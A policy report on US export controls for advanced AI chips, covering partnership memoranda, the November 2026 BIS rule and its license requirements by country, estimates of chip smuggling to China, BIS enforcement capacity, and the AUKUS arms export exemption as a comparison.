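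The full package may also include more than a country wants. A government that hopes to train its own models needs chips and electricity, and may have little use for an American model or a farming application. The Carnegie Endowment points out that American technology will have to compete with homegrown alternatives in countries such as India. But a country with few AI engineers might prefer the whole package because it could start using the system sooner.

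### Memoranda with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

The United States also signed technology memoranda, which it calls Technology Prosperity Deals, with individual allies. The United Kingdom signed in September 2025, and Japan and South Korea followed in October. All three memoranda cover AI and quantum computing. The British one also emphasizes nuclear energy. The other two cover research security, space and next-generation mobile networks, and include plans for joint efforts to export AI systems to other countries.

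None of the partnership memorandums sets aside a number of chips or exempts a buyer from a license. The three countries already had license-free access through A:5, so their governments had little reason to ask for it. Two days after South Korea signed its memorandum, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and companies including Samsung and Hyundai. Korean buyers without a Chinese parent could have ordered those chips without the memorandum, although the timing made the two look connected.

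Political agreements of this kind are also easy to interrupt. Washington suspended work on the British deal in December 2025 because it was dissatisfied with wider trade talks, which included disputes over food standards and Britain's digital services tax. British companies kept their license-free access to chips because that access came from the export regulations, not the memorandum.

Pax Silica has not replaced these bilateral deals. Sweden signed one after joining the group, according to remarks reprinted under the title *Pax Silica*.

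### What can a partner insist on?

| Instrument | Can demand | Can hope for | Must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | Nothing enforceable | Investment projects and goodwill in license reviews | Nothing legally binding, though Washington may ask it to stay out of China's framework |
| San Francisco Declaration | Nothing enforceable | Common security standards that BIS might later recognize | Cooperate in protecting technology, as a political commitment |
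| American AI Exports Program | Nothing for the host country | Federal financing and faster license review for the companies | The companies must offer a full package and obey US export controls |
| Technology Prosperity Deals | No chips or exemptions | Joint research and commercial projects | Cooperate in the listed fields, as a political commitment |

These commitments are of little help to an applicant that is refused a license. The applicant can appeal to BIS, but it has to argue from the export regulations. It could mention that its government signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and an official might find that relevant, but a promise to "endeavor" would not oblige BIS to approve the sale. The applicant also has little recourse in American courts, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

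A buyer covered by a published exemption is in a stronger position. A Japanese company in October 2026 did not have to persuade anyone that Japan was a trusted partner, because the regulations already allowed the sale. BIS would have had to change the regulations or impose a specific restriction to stop it.

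## Which countries need a US license now?

Since November 19, 2026, a buyer in most countries, including Poland and Switzerland, can get advanced AI chips without a US license if it has no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. Exporters need a license to ship to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar and China. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS has added because of diversion risk. A separate control covers data centers anywhere, including in allied countries, that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

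These terms come from the rule that BIS issued in November 2026 to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while BIS was still collecting comments. Following an executive order, the text uses "super intelligence" or "SI" chips for what earlier rules called AI chips.

BIS (2026) says in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." So when a government seeks better terms, the officials who answer its questions may not be the ones who made the decision.

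### The terms by country

The table assumes a buyer with no parent in a D:5 country or Macau that wants chips in the top controlled category.

| Destination | Examples | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries on none of the lists below | Japan, Germany, Poland, Switzerland, India | No |
| The five countries added in November 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale |
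| United Arab Emirates | | Yes, except for buyers named by BIS |
| Other countries in D:1 or D:4 | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kazakhstan | Yes |
| D:5 countries and Macau | China, Iran | Yes |

Israel is in D:4 but presumably keeps its exemption from the 2023 rule, since BIS has restored the earlier requirements.

Poland and Switzerland need no license because BIS removed the worldwide requirement that the Diffusion Rule had created. The remaining requirements apply to listed destinations, and neither country is on any of the lists. A Polish AI gigafactory with 100,000 chips now needs neither room in a national quota nor government assurances, as long as it has no Chinese parent and does not rent too much of its capacity to Chinese companies.

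Polish and Swiss buyers had been getting chips on these terms since May 2025. But the Diffusion Rule had not been formally rescinded, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. In November 2025 Senator Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release announcing the change was a rule. Agencies have to submit rules to Congress, so if the press release counted as one, it could have been open to challenge. The formal rescission a year later removed most of this uncertainty. Morrison Foerster notes that it also ended the export controls on model weights.

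### From a trusted list to a suspect list

The two rules have opposite defaults. The Diffusion Rule required a license for exports to every country, then exempted 18 allies from most of the requirement. Countries that BIS had not considered carefully, or had found slightly lacking, ended up with a quota. Under the November rule, a country faces no country-based requirement unless BIS lists it. BIS would have to decide that Portugal, for example, was a diversion risk before restricting it.

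This suits most allies much better. It puts Poland and Germany on the same terms, and Washington no longer has to rank its allies. It is harder on the five countries that BIS lists, because they can no longer say they are in the same group as most of the world. Under the Diffusion Rule, all five were in the middle group with Poland, India and Israel.

The standard for listing a country is not very clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in one passage and an "unacceptable" risk in another. These are different tests, since a risk can be above normal but still acceptable. The rule's summary gives the same general reason for all five. It explains how the government can add a country but not how a country can get off the list.

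The Secretary of Commerce can easily add one after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments have no stated role, as with the UAE's list of exempt buyers.

The bureau also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system, and it can restrict individual companies. It also mentions import restrictions, which could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with chips. An unlisted country therefore has some reason to police its own data centers, but it is unclear what counts as tolerating evasion. US officials might not be able to tell a government that investigates slowly because it has too few inspectors from one that is unwilling to investigate.

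### An exemption for American companies

Suppose a Malaysian company, a subsidiary of Amazon and a subsidiary of the Japanese telecom company NTT each want to put 5,000 H100s in a data center in Malaysia. Amazon's subsidiary does not need a license, provided the exporter reports the sale. The other two do, because the exemption covers only companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

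Japan was in the top group of the Diffusion Rule, so NTT could have applied for universal validated end user status on nearly the same terms as Amazon. Japan fares better as a destination under the November rule, because buyers there no longer have to sign a certification. But a Japanese company now faces worse terms than an American one when both build in Southeast Asia or Brazil. This is a real loss for an ally with large cloud or telecom companies of its own.

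The security argument for the difference is that US investigators and courts can easily reach an American parent company, which has a lot to lose by breaking US export law. But Japan also has export controls and courts, and the rule could have exempted companies from close allies that accepted the same reporting. The exemption also favors American business, because a Malaysian customer who does not want to wait for a license can rent chips from Amazon.

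American cloud companies have gained in another way, because the November rule has no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's 7 percent cap on the computing power they could put in any one middle-group country.

The exemption does not cover the older groups. An American company that wants chips for its own data center in Saudi Arabia or Qatar still needs a license, although BIS has not singled out either country as a new diversion risk. In the UAE, whether the company needs a license depends on whether it is on the July 2026 list. Microsoft can therefore supply its data centers in Malaysia and Abu Dhabi without a license, but would need one to supply a data center in Riyadh.

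Being on the list also affects companies that design their own chips. A manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that certain advanced chips it makes for other firms are controlled data-center chips, unless it can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places that need a license for AI chips. A Singaporean start-up may now have more trouble getting a less powerful chip made, even if the chip falls below the limits.

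### Singapore

Singapore helped found Pax Silica and was one of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, 2026, promising to help the United States protect sensitive technology. BIS dated its announcement of the new rule the same day. The text became public the next day, and from November 19, when the rule took effect, exporters needed a license to send that technology to Singapore.

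Washington may want a country's help because chips are diverted through it. US officials had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected diversion to China. But Singapore got no visible credit for signing.

Singapore's government responded quickly and cautiously. On November 17, its digital development and trade ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). In *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026), a government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" and said it did not condone companies that used their association with it to get around other countries' laws. Singapore was also discussing the measure with US authorities.

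This response defends Singapore's conduct without denying that companies there may have helped Chinese buyers. It implies that particular firms are at fault. If so, Singapore's best case for removal from the list would be evidence that it catches such firms, though BIS has not said what evidence it would accept.

The effect on a local buyer depends on where it wants the chips. A Singaporean cloud company ordering 5,000 H100s for a site in Singapore needed no license in October 2026 and needs one now. If it puts them in Frankfurt instead, the new country requirement does not apply, because it depends on where the chips are going. The Diffusion Rule would have treated this company as a middle-group buyer even in Germany. The November rule gives Singaporean companies more freedom abroad than the Diffusion Rule would have, but its new restrictions at home do not help a government that wants data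 centers on its own territory.

Exporters had almost no time to adjust. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way, but orders that had not shipped by November 19 needed a license.

### Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Official responses from the other four governments are harder to find. Malaysia and Thailand have a lot at stake. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) says Chinese companies use data centers in both countries to train AI models. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the region's data-center industry as booming and says Washington is trying to close a loophole used by Chinese firms.

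Data-center operators in these countries need licenses for new chips, and they may also lose Chinese customers under the separate control on remote access. A nearby American competitor doesn't need the licenses, but it could lose Chinese customers too. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers still needs the licenses, which seems hard to justify by anything it has done.

Of the five countries, only Brazil is outside Southeast Asia, and the rule's summary does not explain why it is treated differently from its neighbors. A Brazilian official who wants the requirement lifted is in much the same position as Polish officials in January 2025, who asked what their country had done wrong and got no specific answer.

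### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could usually rent one in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that position. BIS still controls the chip's movement, but it now considers who will use the chip afterward.

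An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. The rule also requires exporters and data centers to check who owns and controls their customers.

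An H100 is rated at 15,800 TPP, so 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. It is also about 200 GB300s, which would fill fewer than three of the 72-chip racks Nvidia sells them in. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer that stayed under the threshold at a single data center could therefore fine-tune models or run them for customers, but could not train a very large one in a useful time.

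An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among connected sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites with a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train one large model, but it could work well for running a finished one.

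The rule is less clear about how BIS adds up customers' computing power. It refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to power for "an entity". Ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would put a data center over the limit if BIS counts them together, but none would come close if it counts them separately. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the counting method key issues for public comments, and suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power for these customers separate.

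The license requirement also covers chips that are already installed. Suppose a data center in Warsaw buys 2,000 H100s for Polish customers, which requires no license, and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. It would need a license for the rental, even though the chips have not left the building. A company that bought the chips secondhand would need one too.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for one that has all the chips it wants. The rule also includes claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable.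 An operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion would have reason to contest them.

One large exemption from the license requirement covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see on shopping sites and social media. BIS considers these less of a threat. But the same chips can also train language models, so the exemption depends on someone checking how they are used.

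### How will BIS decide on applications?

BIS says it will review applications under the remote-access control case by case. The rule's summary doesn't include a standard for reviewing ordinary purchases in the five newly listed countries. That standard will largely determine how much the new requirement burdens them. With a presumption of approval, a Singaporean buyer would mainly face paperwork and a wait. Under case-by-case review, officials would have more room to ask for inspections, limits on customers or assurances from the buyer's government, and the five countries could end up negotiating for chips much as the Gulf states did.

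Even a favorable review standard would not guarantee a quick decision. G42 waited six months for its license despite a presumption of approval.

Buyers in China can get case-by-case review for the H200, but BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a presumption of denial for buyers elsewhere with a Chinese parent. Oddly, a Chinese company that wants 1,000 H200s may therefore have a better chance if it asks to install them in Shenzhen than if its subsidiary asks to install them in Kuala Lumpur. If the company instead rents the same chips from a Malaysian data center, the operator's application gets case-by-case review. BIS might justify the difference by the special conditions on sales to China, but it could attach conditions to a sale in Malaysia too.

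The rule appears unchanged as of early December. *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026), published on December 3, still describes the controls as BIS announced them in November. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, about a month before existing data centers need licenses, and can change the rule at any time.

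## Which approach better keeps chips from being diverted?

Published estimates of chip smuggling do not show whether tiered rules or negotiated deals prevent more diversion, because they do not compare the two. The largest alleged cases ran through Southeast Asia, where buyers in Singapore and Malaysia needed no license unless they had a Chinese parent company. Either approach could have let US officials examine such sales more closely, but only if BIS had enough staff. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers stationed abroad.

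### How many chips reached China?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing power, estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

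Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. First, it added up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of gray-market sellers in China by what each probably sold in a year, using figures from journalists who had interviewed dealers, and got 700,000. The final estimate combines the two results.

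The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that officials and journalists have found about a quarter of it. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a total of about 350,000, and a rate of 10 percent would imply 2.8 million.

Other estimates are similar, though partly because they share a method. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, built the seller model that Epoch AI adapted. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

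Customs records provide separate evidence on diversion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one country recording where goods were made and the other where they were sent. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 individual shipments, worth only $13.4 million in all, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It counted only shipments whose records named restricted chips, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

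### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged total in Epoch AI's list. No court had ruled on the allegations in either case when Epoch AI published the estimate in April 2026.

The larger case involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the servers to China in the indictment, although they allege that most of what the main buyer ordered at the defendants' direction went there.

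Prosecutors also say this buyer had far too little space to store or use the servers. If so, an inspector could have become suspicious just by visiting. BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before the indictment, which shows that it can stop sales to one suspicious company without restricting a whole country.

The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. According to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that any chips went to China. Some could have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and it has opened an internal investigation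 into its export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company together, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police looked into suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offenses. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

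### Location, ownership and remote use

Suppose a data center in Kuala Lumpur buys 1,000 H100s. The purchase could benefit a Chinese company in three ways, and a check that catches one can miss the other two.

The chips could be diverted to China. An inspector can detect this by counting the chips and checking their serial numbers against the seller's records. Chips that report their own location could make the count cheaper.

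The chips could stay in Kuala Lumpur but belong to a Chinese company's subsidiary. A count would then find no chips missing, and officials would need corporate records to find the problem. Quartz (2026) reports concerns that Chinese AI companies had used overseas subsidiaries to buy advanced Nvidia chips without licenses after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that such purchases had required licenses all along. Ownership can also be hard to establish. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

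Finally, a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could keep all 1,000 chips and rent them to a Chinese developer. Officials wouldn't discover this by counting the chips or checking a company register. They would need the data center's customer records, and perhaps evidence of who was behind each customer. In June 2025, Malaysia was checking a report that Chinese engineers had traveled there to build AI models on local servers and planned to take the models home, according to Fortune (2025).

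Rented chips may matter as much as smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of it from domestic chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes remote use, which was generally legal until BIS restricted it in November 2026. Better policing of shipments would therefore not have affected a large part of China's supply.

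### What officials can see under each approach

| Approach | Location of the chips | Owner | Remote users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-country list | Little after the sale, unless the rule requires reports | The seller checks | Little, unless a separate rule covers them |
| Company validation | Regular inventory reports and possible inspections | Officials check before approval | Regular customer reports |
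| Negotiated deal with inspections | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms, up to real-time monitoring |
| Individual license | The stated destination, with a possible later check | Officials check before shipment | Whatever the application requires |

A trusted-country list gives officials the least information. BIS relies on sellers to spot suspicious customers and on the partner's government to police its own market. This is a reasonable way to save effort when the partner has good customs officers and prosecutors, but companies in a trusted country can still break the rules.

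BIS's *News and Updates* describes two recent settlements involving countries that the Diffusion Rule put in its top group. The German company Bosch sent about $72 million of sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without the required licenses. The American company Applied Materials shipped chipmaking machines to South Korea for assembly and then on to a restricted Chinese customer. Neither case involved AI chips, and both companies sold their own products directly, not through a smuggling network. Still, Germany's and South Korea's trusted status would not have made these sales harder to carry out.

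A list can also shift diversion to other countries. Brokers who lose easy access in Malaysia may set up in a country where buyers still need no license, such as India under the November 2026 rule. C4ADS has already found shipments through India.

The Entity List becomes more important when whole countries are exempt, because sales to listed companies need a license no matter where those companies are. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren wrote that BIS had added no entities to the list since October 9, 2025. BIS had added 142 entities earlier in 2025, but a company that starts smuggling after the last update can keep buying as an ordinary customer.

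**Company validation** can cover all three risks. Under the 2024 data-center program, a validated company in Megaspeed's position would have had to report its inventory to the US government twice a year, and either reveal any large shortfall or lie about it.

The weakness of validation is that smugglers won't apply for it, so it helps only if companies without it face other limits or checks. Before November 2026, most such companies in Singapore and Malaysia faced neither. BIS also has to be willing to withdraw validated status. In August 2025 it withdrew the status from foreign-owned chip factories in China and gave them 120 days to obtain licenses, but it did this to change policy and did not accuse the factories of diverting anything.

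**A negotiated deal** can include any terms the two governments agree on. It usually covers a few very large buyers, which makes inspections manageable. In the Gulf, for example, two companies held the licenses for 70,000 GB300s. Washington can also use negotiations to improve a partner's controls. BIS reports that recent trade agreements with several countries require them to align with US export controls and coordinate on enforcement.

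When the terms of a negotiated deal are unpublished, as in the Gulf, outsiders cannot verify how good its checks against diversion are. An official applying a published security standard has no investment to gain, but a negotiator who also wants investment may accept weaker inspections to get it.

Individual licensing lets officials review information about a sale before the chips leave, while they can still deny the application. How much they learn depends on what they ask. Under the January 2026 rule for sales to China, for example, BIS requires the applicant to list remote users from China and seven other places, and to show that the buyer screens its customers. BIS could ask for much the same when a buyer in Thailand or Brazil applies.

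Applicants supply most of this information, so a front company with convincing documents might get a license. BIS can visit the buyer first, but it seldom does. In fiscal 2025, it completed 54 such checks before shipment for all the products it controls. It processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 560 for each check.

### Does BIS have enough people?

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, including 54 before shipment. Its officers posted at embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of them. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that there were 12 of these officers that June, with plans for 30. If there were 12 all year, each did an average of about 135 checks, often in several countries and on products ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. A thorough count of a cluster with tens of thousands of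 chips would take time away from many smaller checks.

License processing has slowed too, from an average of 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 62 in 2025. Most of the slowdown came before the Trump administration took office, since BIS gives an average of 60 days for 2024, though Warren blames the current leadership. BIS also points to a 43-day government shutdown in 2025 and notes that 62 days is under the 90-day legal benchmark.

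Chip companies wait longer than average for export licenses. In the first half of 2025, licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also found waits far above the official averages, although its survey overrepresented semiconductor exports. The best security argument for exempting close allies is that reviewers would have more time to examine riskier sales elsewhere.

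Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle (Torres, *Export Controls Are Entering a New Era*, 2026). He asked for enforcement funding to rise from $122 million to $301 million. BIS's full request for fiscal 2027 was $450 million and 1,077 positions, up from the 830 positions it requested for fiscal 2026 (BIS, 2025). The new money would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026).

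More money alone may not be enough. BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, yet GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau had not assessed how many staff it would need in the long term or what skills they should have. The Commerce Department as a whole has since lost about 20 percent of its staff. Warren asked how many of them had worked at BIS.

BIS reports 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 the year before, and about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties, up from $16 million. One case, against the design-software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total in civil penalties alone, so the increase in penalties is weak evidence of how many chip smugglers BIS caught.

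### What partner governments can do themselves

A dozen American officers cannot replace a country's own customs service and police. They need the host government's consent to inspect a building, while local police can search it and local prosecutors can charge its owners. Every American approach therefore works better when the partner country enforces its own rules.

Malaysia has tightened its controls on AI chips under US pressure. In March 2025, its trade minister said Washington wanted the country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export powerful American AI chips or ship them through the country. The permit rule gives Malaysian customs a legal reason to stop a server on its way to China, even if the American seller did nothing wrong.

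The permit covers only the movement of chips, so it doesn't affect a data center that keeps its chips and rents them to Chinese customers. It works against smugglers only if customs officers look for undeclared cargo. Epoch AI's trade figures combine 2024 and 2025, so they cannot show whether shipments fell after the permit began.

Singapore has used its ordinary criminal law. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 prosecutors brought more fraud and money-laundering charges against four people, and new charges against four companies, over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. By November, Singapore and Malaysia were stepping up investigations, and a Chinese national faced charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up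 Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, a common configuration, that would be about 7,300 chips.

According to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026), Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro. The two governments did work together on at least one case, when they jointly inspected Megaspeed. But investigating an American manufacturer's sales requires records and witnesses in the United States, which Singapore's police cannot collect alone.

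The November 2026 license requirement may also discourage other governments from looking for smugglers. Singapore had prosecuted suspected offenders and let US agents inspect a company on its territory, and BIS still restricted its access to chips. A government with a similar problem might conclude that finding smugglers is more likely to reduce its access than to protect it. The threat of restrictions could also push a lax government to act, and it is too early to know which effect will be stronger.

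### Why the approaches are hard to compare

Most of the alleged smuggling happened under the 2023 rules, because the alternatives have barely been in effect. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. G42's first chips under the Gulf framework arrived in May 2026, after the period Epoch AI studied, and the November 2026 rule is a few weeks old.

Even the trend under the 2023 rules is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling to China rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, but the rise does not isolate the effect of license-free access for partners. Nvidia was also producing more powerful chips, and in April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip it had allowed China to buy. That restriction gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

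In these cases, large, fast-growing buyers in transit hubs received billions of dollars of hardware without routine reports to BIS, and investigators spent months or years reconstructing where it went. Requiring such buyers to report their stock, owners and customers would address that weakness. The US government could impose the requirement through a published validation program or negotiate it country by country, but the published program would reach more buyers for each hour of officials' time.

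BIS could make the comparison easier with information it already collects. Its annual report gives the number of end-use checks but not how many involved AI chips or how many found chips missing. If BIS published those two figures separately for licensed, validated and license-free buyers, Congress and allied governments could see which group loses the most chips.

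## Has the United States given allies access by right to other sensitive technology?

The United States has given some allies license-free access to arms and other sensitive goods, but always with exclusions. Since September 2024, an exemption that Congress wrote into law has let approved companies in Australia and the United Kingdom get many American military goods without a license. Since 2011, an exception that BIS can change has let buyers in a longer list of friendly countries get many other controlled goods without a license. For nuclear technology, the United States negotiates with one country at a time, but Congress set the minimum terms in advance and reviews each agreement.

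An agency can revoke an exception that exists only in its own regulations. A statutory exemption is harder to revoke because the government has to follow the terms Congress set for ending it. An international agreement adds an obligation to another government. License-free access to AI chips has always been based only on regulations, including the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for 18 allies.

### The AUKUS exemption

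An American company normally needs a license from the State Department to export anything on the US Munitions List, which covers technical data and services as well as weapons. The requirement was awkward for AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021, because the three countries planned to develop advanced military technology together.

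In December 2023 Congress told the president to exempt the other two countries once they passed a test, which the U.S. Code (2023) sets out. Each country needed export controls "comparable to those of the United States", and it had to give the United States a comparable exemption from its own controls. The law lists what a comparable system must include:

- US approval before anyone reexports American arms to a third country
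- Binding promises from end users about how they will use the arms and who else may receive them
- A procedure like a watchlist, and full cooperation with US law enforcement
- A list of controlled defense items
- Controls on technology that people send electronically, and on sharing unclassified defense information with foreign nationals
- Rules on violations and penalties

The president had 120 days to decide whether each country passed. If a country passed, he had to exempt it immediately. If it failed, he had to tell Congress which elements fell short and what the country needed to do, then reassess it at least every 120 days. The first deadline fell in April 2024, and in August the State Department told Congress that both countries had passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). Poland had no such procedure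 to rely on when its officials asked in January 2025 why BIS had put it in the middle group.

The exemption depends on the company as well as the country. An Australian or British company must become an "Authorized User" by agreeing to compliance terms and passing a review by its own government and the State Department. American companies qualify if they are registered with the department and eligible for licenses. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) reports that more than 700 Australian and British entities had become Authorized Users by December 2025.

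Everyone in a transaction has to qualify, and the goods have to stay in the three countries. A qualifying British engine maker can receive an American drawing without a license, but it needs another form of permission to pass the drawing to a supplier in Germany, or to one in Bristol that is not an Authorized User. In December 2025 the department added a separate exemption for some transfers that support the three countries' armed forces.

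### What the exemption leaves out

Some items still need a license even when every company involved qualifies. For example, Congress excluded complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. The State Department's longer Excluded Technology List includes electric submarine motors, according to the National Law Review, even though the partnership is best known for its plan to supply Australia with submarines.

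The department checked three months of license requests for Australia and the United Kingdom against its list of excluded items, and found that the list would block about 18 percent of them from using the exemption. Some of the rest would not have qualified either, since the exemption also depends on who the parties are. The department processed the requests for excluded items in 16.6 days on average, compared with BIS's 76 days for chip licenses to allies in early 2025. The two agencies review different goods, but an ally might reasonably prefer a license in about two weeks to an exemption with many exclusions.

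Representative Michael McCaul, then the top Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, welcomed the exemption but complained that it left out too many items critical to AUKUS, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. In December 2025 Congress ordered regular reviews of the list of excluded items. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports*, the State Department may keep an item on the list only if a statute requires it or national security requires continued licensing. The department must also justify each addition or removal to Congress.

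### How much trade has used it?

Public figures show how many companies can use the exemption, but not how much they trade under it. The count of 700 Authorized Users includes any that signed up and never received a shipment. When the State Department introduced the exemption in 2024, it predicted "billions of dollars" of license-free trade. The department has to report to Congress every year on how the exemption is working, so it could publish a figure for actual trade.

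The exemption also covers only commercial sales. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of defense trade between the United States and Australia went through Foreign Military Sales, in which the US government sells to another government. In February 2026 senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters confirming that they wanted to maximize use of the available exemptions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). This suggests they thought companies could use them more.

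An earlier attempt had a firmer legal basis but apparently less success. In 2007, the United States signed defense trade treaties with Britain and Australia that also let approved companies trade without licenses. The treaties took effect in 2012 and 2013. The Aerospace Industries Association (2024), an American industry group, said that companies did not use these exemptions widely because the requirements were strict and the paperwork excessive. The association was lobbying for a generous AUKUS exemption at the time, but Congress would have had less reason to create a new exemption if the treaties had worked well.

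The treaties are also hard to update. Under the American law that put them into effect, Congress must pass legislation before the governments can make most changes to the detailed arrangements, including changes to the criteria for excluding items. This protects allies from a sudden withdrawal but makes it harder to fix a requirement that turns out to be too strict.

### Strategic Trade Authorization

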